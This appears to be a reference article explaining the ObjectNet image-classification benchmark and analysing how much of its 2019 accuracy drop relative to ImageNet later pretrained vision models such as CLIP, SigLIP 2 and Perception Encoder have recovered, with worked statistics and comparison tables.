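# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop large pretrained vision models have recovered

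## What ObjectNet is and how its accuracy drop is measured

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers at MIT and IBM released it in 2019. They paid people to photograph objects at home and randomly assigned each object's position, the camera angle and the room, so a chair may lie on its side in a bathroom. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) found that the leading classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on the same kinds of object in ImageNet, the collection used to train them. Developers have since trained much larger models on images and text from the web, and these score higher on ObjectNet. How much of the 2019 drop they have recovered depends on the models, which scores one compares and how one compares them.

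### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most nouns in English. Its makers took categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, then searched the web for candidate pictures and paid crowd workers to check them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most research uses a smaller part of it chosen for a yearly competition, with 1,000 categories, none of them a subtype of another. The 2012 contest had 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, taken from Flickr and other search engines (ImageNet, 2012). "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on those 50,000 validation images.

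Each picture has one recorded label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's first choice is that label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five highest-ranked choices. The organizers allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several objects, and they did not want to penalize a model for correctly naming one that wasn't the recorded label. The instructions for OpenAI's *CLIP*, a classifier from 2021, include a typical ranking for one picture, in which "snake" comes first with about 65%, "turtle" second with about 12%, and three other names follow with less than 4% each. If the recorded label were "turtle", this answer would count as wrong under top-1 and right under top-5.

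A model can score highly on ImageNet without being able to recognize objects in every position. People post photographs on Flickr for others to see, and Barbu and colleagues argue that this leaves out many backgrounds, rotations, lighting conditions and unusual specimens. According to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, they particularly wanted to avoid showing objects head-on, in iconic positions, or in expected settings, such as plates stacked in a kitchen. ImageNet's training and test pictures come from the same kinds of source and share these patterns. A model can therefore learn that a flat round thing in a kitchen is probably a plate, or that a chair has its legs at the bottom, and score better on the test as a result.

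Experimenters in other sciences call such a misleading association a confound and add controls to deal with it. ObjectNet controls for object rotation, camera viewpoint and background room by assigning them at random, so none of them should indicate what the object is.

### How the photographs were made

ObjectNet's makers started with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55, including some that were hard to move (such as beds), unsafe to handle (such as fire alarms) or defined differently by different workers (such as armbands). They also removed 52 that proved too rare in people's homes, such as golf clubs, which left 313 classes.

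Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took the pictures with their phones. A worker first saw ten object names and picked one that was in the house, or asked for ten more. The system offered rarer objects more often, since otherwise the easiest classes would have swamped the rest. It described each object in one to four words and showed no example picture, so as not to steer people toward a particular kind of chair or mug. (Forks and spoons were the exception. Workers could not agree on which face was the front, so the makers supplied rough sketches.)

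The phone then showed the worker how to pose the object, using a rectangular box whose labelled faces stood for parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from an ordinary position to the assigned one, and another showed where to hold the camera. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the box, which stayed on the camera screen as an overlay. Barbu and colleagues found the overlay essential because people could not reliably remember a rotation.

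ObjectNet uses 4 rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom, washroom), 3 viewpoints (from the top, at 45 degrees, from the side) and 50 rotations spread over a sphere. This gives 600 possible combinations per class, but the average class has only about 160 photographs, so most combinations never occur for a given class. Measuring the effect of the room, for example, therefore requires pooling many pictures that also differ in other ways.

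The team received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers, checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. The largest group of rejects, 23% of the images, were photographs of a screen, sent by workers who did not have the object. The team excluded them because such pictures are very easy for models. A further 20% came from centralized workplaces, where many workers' pictures would have shared the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room, a visible face or other private information, and some images failed on several counts. The checkers were told to reject only clear violations, since a stricter check would have favoured pictures that are easy for people. Barbu and colleagues defend the labels of the remaining difficult pictures by noting that workers tended to get either nearly all of their assignments right or nearly all of them wrong.

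Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 are also among ImageNet's 1,000. These 113 classes contain 18,574 ObjectNet images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). They matter more than the rest for measuring the drop because a classifier trained only on ImageNet cannot output the labels of the other 200 classes.

### Rules and limits

ObjectNet has no training set, and its license forbids tuning any model's parameters on its images. A model trained on some of the photographs might learn patterns specific to the collection, and the test would then measure much the same thing as ImageNet does.

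The license's one other special clause, reproduced on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, requires anyone who posts an image from the set on the web to keep the red border around it. The border is meant to help catch test images that leak into training data. Developers now gather so many training images from the web that test images can slip in unnoticed, as had already happened between ImageNet and a well-known set of bird photographs. Developers can recognize a picture with a red border as a test image and use a reverse image search to find out whose test set it belongs to. Testers must remove the border before they show the image to a model. The official description says the border is one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the original files, so a tester who follows the description leaves a thin red line around every photograph.

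Barbu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. All the objects are moderately sized indoor items that a person can pick up and turn without danger or damage. Some are more likely than others to appear in someone's hand, and some classes tend to have a particular colour. Some objects balance better than others on their side or upside down, so the poses in the photographs still depend partly on the class. The recorded rotation is the one the worker was asked for, and workers matched it only to within about 20 degrees. Borji also notes in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) that the dataset has its own biases.

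ObjectNet's makers did not tell workers where in a room to put the object or how much clutter to leave around it. They also meant the pictures to be easy in other respects, with the object near the centre and rarely hidden. The accuracy drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet therefore includes the effects of both the three properties they chose to vary and any other differences between phone snapshots taken at home and pictures from Flickr.

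### Contrastive pretraining and zero-shot classification

The classifiers of 2019 learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed set of categories. Many later models learn from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's training method is contrastive image-text pretraining. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics compactly.

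Training involves two neural networks. An image encoder F turns a picture x into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and a text encoder G turns a caption y into a vector of the same size. Both vectors have length 1, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At each step the training program takes a batch of B pictures with their B captions and computes, for every picture i and every caption j,

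A(i, j) = exp( F(xᵢ) · G(yⱼ) / τ )

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly small differences count. The true pairs are those with i = j. For picture i the program then computes the loss

−log [ A(i, i) / ( A(i, 1) + A(i, 2) + … + A(i, B) ) ]

which is small when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to all the others. The program does the same in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures, averages everything, and adjusts both encoders to bring the average down. After many such steps, matching pictures and captions have similar vectors and mismatched ones do not. The scale is large: for their model BASIC, Pham and colleagues used 6.6 billion pairs and batches of 65,536, so that each picture had to be told apart from 65,535 wrong captions at a time.

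Nothing in this training fixes a set of categories. To use the model as a classifier, one supplies the categories afterwards, as text:

1. Write down the candidate list, the names among which the model must choose.
2. Put each name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a chair", and run the text encoder on each sentence.
3. Run the image encoder on the picture.
4. Compute the cosine between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector, and choose the name with the highest value.

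This is zero-shot classification. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the picture has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the three candidate names are chair (0.28, 0.96), backpack (0, 1) and teapot (−0.6, 0.8).

| Class name | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 | 0.80 |
| backpack | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
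| teapot | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.00 |

The model answers "chair". In practice the cosines are much closer together. In an OpenAI demonstration, CLIP compares a picture of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and gives them probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100 before converting them into probabilities, so the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog". Modest changes in wording can therefore change the model's answer.

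In older research, "zero-shot" meant that a model had seen no training examples of a class. Pham and colleagues point out that web-trained models do not meet that standard, since a training picture of a dog may well have come from a file named "my_golden_retriever.jpg". For these models, the term is used more loosely to mean that they were not trained on the task's labelled examples. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for overlaps with their test sets and detected none with ObjectNet.

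A researcher can also use such a model without class names by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors from the image encoder while the encoder stays fixed. Training the probe requires labelled pictures, and ObjectNet's license forbids using its pictures for this. The natural substitute is to train the probe on ImageNet labels, which limits it to ImageNet's fixed categories again.

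### Two measures of recovery

The ObjectNet gap is a model's ImageNet accuracy minus its ObjectNet accuracy, in percentage points. Barbu and colleagues describe a "40-45% drop", meaning percentage points. A fall from 80% to 40% accuracy is a drop of 40 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

One way to measure progress is to ask how much of the old gap has gone:

recovered share = (old gap − new gap) / old gap

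The recovered share of the drop is 0% if the new model has the same gap as the old one and 100% if the new model is equally accurate on both test sets. Radford and colleagues also stated progress this way when they reported that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet and a group of other test sets, including ObjectNet, by up to 75%.

The other way leaves ImageNet out and asks how far the model has come toward human performance on ObjectNet itself:

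share of the distance to human accuracy = (new ObjectNet score − old ObjectNet score) / (human score − old ObjectNet score)

The two can differ a good deal. The table below uses invented scores and assumes human accuracy is 95%, roughly the preliminary figure that Barbu and colleagues give.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap | Recovered share | Share of the distance to human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
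| Old model | 75 | 35 | 40 | – | – |
| Model A | 85 | 75 | 10 | 75% | 67% |
| Model B | 65 | 55 | 10 | 75% | 33% |
| Model C | 95 | 75 | 20 | 50% | 67% |

Model B has the same recovered share as model A, although it identifies far fewer ObjectNet pictures correctly. Its gap is small partly because its ImageNet accuracy is low. Model C is as accurate as model A on ObjectNet and more accurate on ImageNet, which widens its gap and lowers its recovered share. Neither formula is wrong, but a model can have a small gap without scoring well on ObjectNet, so readers need both the gap and the ObjectNet accuracy.

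The results also depend on which old model is used as the baseline. Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 and found that ObjectNet and ImageNet scores both rose over those years, while the gap between them stayed about as wide. Choosing an earlier or later baseline should therefore change the recovered share only a little. It has a larger effect on the share of the distance to human accuracy that a new model has covered. With an old score of 15 instead of 35, model A would have covered 75% of that distance instead of 67%.

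Both calculations require ImageNet and ObjectNet scores on the same classes. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many kinds of animal, while ObjectNet has only household objects. Barbu and colleagues therefore measured ImageNet accuracy on only the 113 overlap classes, which turned out to be slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. If model A scored 89% on all of ImageNet but 85% on the overlap classes, using the 89% figure would increase its gap from 10 to 14 points and reduce its recovered share from 75% to 65%. A score over all 313 ObjectNet classes is also not comparable, because it includes 200 that the 2019 comparison left out.

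The candidate list has to match for a different reason. In the example with the chair, add a fourth name, "stool", with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the picture is 0.96, which beats 0.80, and the model now gives the wrong answer to a picture that it had right a moment ago. Adding names can only do harm of this kind. If the correct name has the highest cosine among 1,000 candidates, it also has the highest among any 113 of them that include it, so top-1 accuracy with the shorter list is always at least as high. Comparing an old score from a list of 1,000 with a new score from a list of 113 would credit the new model with progress that came from the easier question. (No such rule connects a list of ObjectNet's 313 names with ImageNet's 1,000, because neither contains the other.)

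Published scores differ in this respect. Pham and colleagues evaluated BASIC on the 18,574 images of the overlap classes but let it choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, and they suspect that names written for ObjectNet would have raised the result. The human figure is also hard to compare, because it comes from seven people who answered which objects were present in a scene rather than choosing one name from a list of 113 or 1,000. If people scored 90% under the models' conditions, model A would have closed 73% of the gap to human accuracy.

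## The original 2019 test of rotation, viewpoint and background

Barbu and colleagues tested six image classifiers, choosing top performers from successive years: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small filters, and all were trained on ImageNet. Without further training, the classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs of the 113 overlap classes than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

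The drop was about this large in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. MIT News reports that accuracy fell from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. These must be top-5 figures, since the best of the six networks reaches only about 83% top-1 on ImageNet. The networks therefore missed the right name for nearly half of the ObjectNet photographs even with five guesses.

### Scores of individual networks

The 2019 paper shows most of its scores only in a graph. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet*, a leaderboard that collects published results, gives numbers for three of them. The table shows these next to ImageNet scores from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

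| Network | ImageNet top-1, all classes (%) | ObjectNet top-1, overlap classes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 6.8 | 49.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 80.1 | 32.2 | 47.9 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 35.8 | 46.7 |

The differences exceed 45 points because the ImageNet scores include classes outside the overlap. Those scores would be a few points lower on the overlap classes alone.

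From AlexNet to NASNet-A, accuracy rose by 26 points on ImageNet and 29 on ObjectNet, so the gap barely narrowed. But AlexNet's gap could hardly have been larger, because its ObjectNet accuracy was only about an eighth of its ImageNet accuracy. For NASNet-A, the proportion was more than two fifths.

The size of the drop also depends on the test software. *Understanding object recognition performance at scale in machines and humans* (Mayo, 2019), a master's thesis by one of ObjectNet's makers, reports a fall of 46 points, from 71% to 25%. For *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) could not obtain the original code, so he wrote his own. The networks he ran on the full photographs scored lower than in the 2019 graph. He suggests this may be because he did not use augmentation, such as testing several altered copies of each picture. The share of the drop that a later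 model has recovered can therefore shift by a few points depending on whose 2019 scores are the baseline.

### The breakdown by room, rotation and viewpoint

To find out why accuracy fell, Barbu and colleagues broke down the results of one network, ResNet-152, by the three controls. For the background room, the calculation went as follows:

1. For each class, compute the network's accuracy in each of the four rooms.
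2. Rank the four rooms from best to worst, separately for each class.
3. Average the accuracy in the best room over all classes, then do the same for the second-best room, and so on.

The best and worst of the four room averages were 15 points apart, though they should have been nearly equal if the room made no difference to the network. The same method gave a spread of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

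Ranking the rooms within each class can show whether a network has learned to expect frying pans in kitchens and soap dispensers in washrooms. Such a network would do better on each object in its usual room, but averaging over all classes in each room could hide this, because the kitchen would raise accuracy on frying pans and lower it on soap dispensers.

Accuracy varied much more with the class of the object than with its rotation, viewpoint or background. ResNet-152 recognized 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

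### How much spread chance produces

Ranking also has a drawback. One room will almost always come out best for a class, even if rooms have no effect at all.

Suppose a network has a 29% chance of recognizing a mug in any room, and there are 41 photographs of mugs in each of the four rooms. The network might get 15 right in the kitchen (37%), 13 in the washroom (32%), 11 in the living room (27%) and 9 in the bedroom (22%), a spread of 15 points due entirely to chance. For the next class, the bedroom might score highest. Averaging each room's accuracy across classes would even out these differences, but ranking the rooms within each class puts the highest score from every class in the first group and the lowest in the last. Averaging each group over 113 classes then makes the spread look very stable but doesn't reduce it.

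Statisticians know this problem from other comparisons between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied it for classifiers whose accuracy may differ between groups of people. They simulated test results for groups with known accuracies and compared the measured differences with the true ones. The measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average, as was every other common measure they tried, even when all groups had the same true accuracy. The error is particularly large when some groups are small. In an example with real census data, a classifier seemed to detect high earners at clearly different rates across groups defined by age and race. After correcting for sampling noise, the researchers could no longer rule out that the rates were equal.

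The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much of ResNet-152's spread is noise. The estimate that follows is this reference's own. It uses the average of 164 images per overlap class that Borji reports, and ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of pictures in one setting, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With four rooms there are about 41 pictures per room, so the standard deviation is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071, or about 7 points. Multiplying this by d₂, a constant used in factory quality control, gives the gap to expect by chance between the highest and lowest of the four rooms. SAS's *D2 Function* defines d₂ as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of n independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction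 of Control Charts* gives 2.059 for four values and 1.693 for three.

| Control | Pictures per class and setting | Standard deviation (points) | d₂ | Spread expected from chance (points) | Reported spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room (4 settings) | 41 | 7.1 | 2.059 | 15 | 15 |
| Viewpoint (3 settings) | 55 | 6.1 | 1.693 | 10 | 15 |

Chance alone could therefore produce a spread as large as the one reported for rooms, and about two thirds of the one for viewpoints.

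These figures are somewhat too high, because the calculation treats all classes as equally difficult. Accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to 0% or 100%, and ResNet-152 recognized almost none of the objects in some classes. If class accuracies typically lie about 20 points from their mean, the expected spreads fall to about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. Unequal class sizes raise the expected spreads, because the overlap classes range from 55 to 284 pictures and accuracy varies more by chance in the small ones.

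Real differences and noise add up as variances (squared standard deviations), so Lum and colleagues' correction subtracts the noise on that scale. Here it leaves a real spread of roughly 11 or 12 points for viewpoint and 3 to 8 for the room. Subtracting 10 from 15 directly would wrongly give 5 points for viewpoint. Because the reported spreads are round numbers, the figure for the room in particular could easily be off by several points. Viewpoint probably did affect ResNet-152, but the evidence that the room did is weak.

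Rotation is harder to assess because there are 50 rotations, and an overlap class has only about three pictures of each. At 29% accuracy, a class would usually have, by chance, some rotation with every picture classified correctly and many with every picture classified incorrectly, so ranking all 50 would produce a spread of around 90 points. Barbu and colleagues report a spread of only 20 points, so they must have grouped the rotations or compared them in some other way, which they do not explain. They warn that some rotations are missing for some classes and that the lower-ranked bars are based on few pictures per class.

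Two checks would separate the effect of the room from noise. The first is to shuffle the room labels at random within each class, rank the rooms again, and repeat this many times to see how large a spread arises by chance. The second is to choose the best room for each class from half of its photographs and measure accuracy in that room on the other half, where an advantage due to chance will disappear.

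### Whether favourable settings restore the lost accuracy

Barbu and colleagues write that accuracy is "mostly restored" to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the control settings in which the network does better. They do not report the restored accuracy or how many settings they kept.

The reported spreads for rotation, viewpoint and background do not seem large enough to explain the whole drop. They add up to 50 points, slightly more than the drop itself, but each spread runs from the worst setting to the best, whereas ResNet-152's 29% accuracy is an average over all settings. If the settings are evenly spaced, the best room and the best viewpoint are each about 7.5 points above the average, and the best rotation is about 10 above. Together they would raise accuracy by 25 points, to 54%. A drop of 40 to 45 points implies that ResNet-152 scored around 69% to 74% on ImageNet pictures of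 these classes, so 15 to 20 points would remain unexplained even if none of the spread were noise. Favourable settings could help more in combination than separately, but the breakdown takes one control at a time, so it cannot show whether they do.

Choosing settings by the network's own score also inflates the result. With 600 possible combinations and only about 164 pictures per class, most combinations that occur will have just one picture. Keeping the best combinations would then mostly mean keeping the pictures that the network got right, which would appear to restore accuracy on any test set. Barbu and colleagues may have selected more coarsely, but the result is still somewhat inflated unless they measured the restored accuracy on pictures not used for the selection.

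One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, nevertheless called the result crucial because it ruled out other main causes of the drop, such as lighting. The reviewer's conclusion does not follow if the selection favoured pictures that were easy for any reason, since well-lit pictures would also have been kept more often. Another reviewer noted that the controls left out clutter and occlusion, and that workers had to hold some objects or place them unnaturally to achieve the assigned rotation. An odd rotation may therefore lower accuracy partly because a hand is in the picture.

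More fundamentally, comparing ObjectNet pictures with each other cannot show the effect of anything they all share. Phone cameras and indoor lighting may lower accuracy in every setting without creating any difference between settings. MIT News reports that many of the photographs come from outside the United States and show objects that may look unfamiliar, such as ripe oranges that are green. A network trained on pictures of orange ones may do badly on green ones in every room and from every angle.

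Dividing the drop among the three controls would also require knowing how often ImageNet shows each class in each room, rotation and viewpoint, and ImageNet has no such labels. A viewpoint can make a large difference within ObjectNet and still explain little of the drop if it is about as common in ImageNet as in ObjectNet. The breakdown is evidence that ResNet-152 was sensitive to some of the controlled properties, but the reported 15, 20 and 15 points are not shares of the drop.

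### The fine-tuning test

Barbu and colleagues had a second argument that the controls made ObjectNet difficult. They reasoned that if the difficulty came from some peculiarity of its photographs, a network should be able to learn that peculiarity from a few examples. They therefore made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and fine-tuned ResNet-152, training it a little further on ObjectNet pictures.

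The team retrained only the last layer, as in a linear probe. This layer converts the features computed by the earlier layers into a class prediction. They did this once with the overlap classes and once with all 313 classes, most of which were new to the network.

| Training pictures per class | Top-1 accuracy, overlap classes (%) | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | – |
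| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

With 64 pictures per class, the team used about half of the dataset for training and the rest for testing. Going from 8 to 16 pictures per class raised accuracy on the overlap classes by 6 points, but going from 16 to 64 added only 5 more.

Barbu and colleagues regard these gains as small compared with those in a survey of 11 other image collections, where training on 8 pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. But networks in that survey seem to have started from one example per class of the new task, while ResNet-152 had already seen about 1,200 ImageNet pictures for each overlap class. Eight more pictures should help it much less, whatever makes ObjectNet difficult. The result for all 313 classes is a fairer comparison in this respect, and 23% with 8 pictures per class is low, although 313 classes of household objects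 are also a lot to tell apart.

Changing only the last layer raised accuracy on the overlap classes from 29% to 50%. That gain of 21 points is about half of the 40 to 45 points that the networks lost. Part of it may have come from a shorter list of candidates, because a last layer trained on the overlap classes chooses among 113 names, while an unmodified ResNet-152 chooses among 1,000 unless the testers block the other 887. Part may also have come from the new layer learning how the typical member of a class differs between the two collections.

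The accuracy that retraining the last layer did not recover is weaker evidence that the controls caused the drop than Barbu and colleagues suggest. A new last layer cannot repair poor features from the earlier layers, whether they are poor because a chair is lying on its side, because the photograph is dim or blurred, or because several other objects are in view. The test therefore shows that ResNet-152's existing features did not separate the classes well in ObjectNet's photographs, but it does not show which property of the photographs caused this.

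A more informative experiment would have the same workers photograph the same objects again, in their usual positions and rooms. With the cameras, homes and objects unchanged, any difference in accuracy would come from the controls on rotation, viewpoint and background. Retraining all the layers would also show whether a network can learn better features from ObjectNet's images, but the dataset's license does not allow outsiders to do this.

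Barbu and colleagues concluded from their results that more data helps, but that the benefits eventually level off. They thought the next large improvement might come from network designs that deal directly with rotation, viewpoint and background. Boris Katz, a member of the team, told MIT News that no dataset can show an object from every angle and in every context. The fine-tuning test gives this view limited support, since it added at most 64 pictures per class and retrained only one layer. It did not show what a network might learn if developers trained every layer on a far larger and more varied dataset.

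## Scores of large pretrained models on ObjectNet since 2019

By April 2025 the best pretrained models recognized about 88% of ObjectNet's photographs of the classes it shares with ImageNet, up from 36% for NASNet-A, one of the newest networks in the 2019 test. ImageNet accuracy rose much less, from 82.5% for NASNet-A to about 85% for the new models. Comparing the published scores overstates the recovery and makes the drop seem to have disappeared, because the ImageNet and ObjectNet scores that developers publish usually cover different classes.

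### Scores from 2020 to 2025

In 2020 Google researchers released BiT, a family of image classifiers pretrained on a large labelled collection and then trained further on ImageNet. The three versions in the table below share one design, a ResNet-152 with layers four times as wide as usual. BiT-S was pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, BiT-M on the 14 million pictures of the full ImageNet collection, and BiT-L on JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million. BiT-S did no better on ObjectNet than NASNet-A, while BiT-L scored 23 points higher. A standard ResNet-50, which is a smaller network, gained only 7 points from the same change of training data.

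Developers began to report zero-shot scores in 2021, with CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares CLIP with two strong classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. FixResNeXt had first learned to predict the hashtags of Instagram photos, and Noisy Student had also learned from many images that an earlier network had labelled. CLIP beat both on ObjectNet, although its ImageNet accuracy was at least 10 points lower.

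Later models kept CLIP's basic method but used more data and usually larger networks. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an openly available model with 18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new model from Meta with Google's SigLIP 2 and several older models.

| Model | Year | Training data | Image encoder (billions of parameters) | Protocol | Candidate list on ObjectNet | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ObjectNet top-1 (%) |
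|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 2020 | 1.3 million labelled pictures | – | Trained on ImageNet | Not stated | 81.3 | 36.0 |
| BiT-M | 2020 | 14 million labelled pictures | – | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Not stated | 85.4 | 47.0 |
| BiT-L | 2020 | 300 million labelled pictures | – | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Not stated | 87.8 | 58.7 |
| FixResNeXt | 2019 | Instagram photos with hashtags | – | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Not stated | 86.4 | 57.8 |
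| Noisy Student | 2020 | ImageNet and machine-labelled pictures | – | Trained on ImageNet and machine labels | Not stated | 88.3 | 68.5 |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million pairs | 0.3 | Linear probe on ImageNet | Not stated | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million pairs | 0.3 | Zero-shot | ObjectNet's names | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| ALIGN | 2021 | 1.7 billion pairs | – | Zero-shot | Not stated | 76.4 | 72.2 |
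| BASIC | 2021 | 6.6 billion pairs | 2.4 | Zero-shot | 1,000 ImageNet names | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 4.8 billion pairs | 1.0 | Zero-shot | Not stated | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 15 billion pairs | 21.7 | Zero-shot | Not stated | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 2 billion pairs | 17.5 | Zero-shot | Listed as 1,000 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 2025 | 10 billion pairs | 1.1 | Zero-shot | 113 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
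| Perception Encoder (largest) | 2025 | 5.4 billion pairs, 22 million videos | 1.9 | Zero-shot | 113 | 85.4 | 88.2 |

The ObjectNet scores cover the overlap classes, while the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The models also trained on different kinds of data. About 5 billion of BASIC's 6.6 billion image-text pairs come from a later version of JFT, whose pictures have class labels instead of captions. Pham and colleagues made a caption for each picture by joining its labels with "and". Bolya and colleagues think JFT is probably tuned to ImageNet, which could explain why BASIC and CoCa score higher on ImageNet than on ObjectNet while Perception Encoder does the opposite. LiT-22B does not fit this explanation, because it also trained on JFT but scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

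CLIP's developers say leaked test photographs could not have raised its ObjectNet score, because they assembled their training set before those photographs appeared. Training sets collected from the web today could include them. For BASIC, Pham and colleagues removed every training picture that closely resembled a test picture in structure.

### Differences in how developers run the test

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model, and these can shift it by several points.

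Zero-shot CLIP scored 72.3% with ObjectNet's own class names. CLIP's developers report that the linear probe lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 3.8 points, but the scores in the table differ by 6.1. The remaining 2.3 points match the gain they report from replacing ImageNet's class names with ObjectNet's, so zero-shot CLIP must have scored about 70.0% with ImageNet's names.

BASIC used ImageNet's names, and if both models had used them, its lead would be about 12 points instead of 10. Even this is uncertain, because the BASIC paper's main results put the model about 10 points ahead of CLIP and ALIGN on ObjectNet, but an appendix gives the lead as 6.6 points, which implies a score of about 79%. The appendix probably describes an earlier test. Pham and colleagues also explain there that they reused ImageNet's names and prompts, so the 82.3% in the main results may come from a test with different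 ones.

For EVA-CLIP-18B, the largest effect comes from how testers fit a photograph into the square that the model takes as input. They can squeeze the whole picture into the square, which distorts its proportions. Or they can shrink it until its shorter side fits and then cut a square from the centre. Sun and colleagues tried both:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
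| Squeeze the whole picture | 83.8 | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| Shrink and cut out the centre | 83.7 | 82.2 | 1.5 |

Squeezing the pictures instead of cutting out the centre makes almost no difference to EVA-CLIP-18B's accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it by 6 points on ObjectNet. Sun and colleagues found that squeezing also lowered DFN5B-CLIP-H/14+'s ObjectNet accuracy by about 6 points. They report the better of the two results for each test set, so EVA-CLIP-18B's headline scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet come from different methods. This has little effect on the gap between those scores, but squeezing every picture would give a gap five times as large as cutting out the centre of every picture.

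Image resolution matters less. EVA-CLIP-18B gained 1.4 points on ObjectNet and 0.1 on ImageNet after some further training on 336×336-pixel images instead of 224×224. BASIC was scored on 224×224 images and Perception Encoder on 448×448, so resolution could account for a point or two of the difference between them.

Sun and colleagues also list ObjectNet as having 1,000 classes and 50,273 images, which would mean they tested on the whole dataset. This is probably a mistake, because their score for InternVL-C, 80.6%, is the same as the one Bolya and colleagues find on the overlap classes. On all 313 classes, Bolya and colleagues find only 67.2%.

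Chance plays a small part. For a model that recognizes 88% of 18,574 photographs, the standard error is

√( 0.88 × 0.12 / 18,574 ) = 0.0024

or about a quarter of a point. The lead of 0.2 points that Perception Encoder has over SigLIP 2 is therefore too small to rank them. Differences of 10 points between models are far beyond chance and larger than any single effect of the test method described here.

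### Recovery by the two measures

The recovered share compares a model's ObjectNet gap with the drop of 40 to 45 points in 2019. For zero-shot CLIP the gap is 76.2 − 72.3 = 3.9 points, which gives

(40 − 3.9) / 40 = 90% to (45 − 3.9) / 45 = 91%.

The other measure uses only ObjectNet scores. ResNet-152 scored 29%, and the preliminary figure for people is about 95%, a gap of about 66 points. CLIP scored 72.3%, which is 43.3 points above ResNet-152 and closes 66% of the gap.

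| Model | ImageNet minus ObjectNet (points) | Recovered share (%) | Share of the distance from 29% to 95% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | 29.1 | 27–35 | 45 |
| Noisy Student | 19.8 | 51–56 | 60 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 19.2 | 52–57 | 56 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 3.9 | 90–91 | 66 |
| BASIC | 3.4 | 92 | 81 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 1.6 | 96 | 81 |
| SigLIP 2 | −3.0 | 107–108 | 89 |
| Perception Encoder | −2.8 | 106–107 | 90 |

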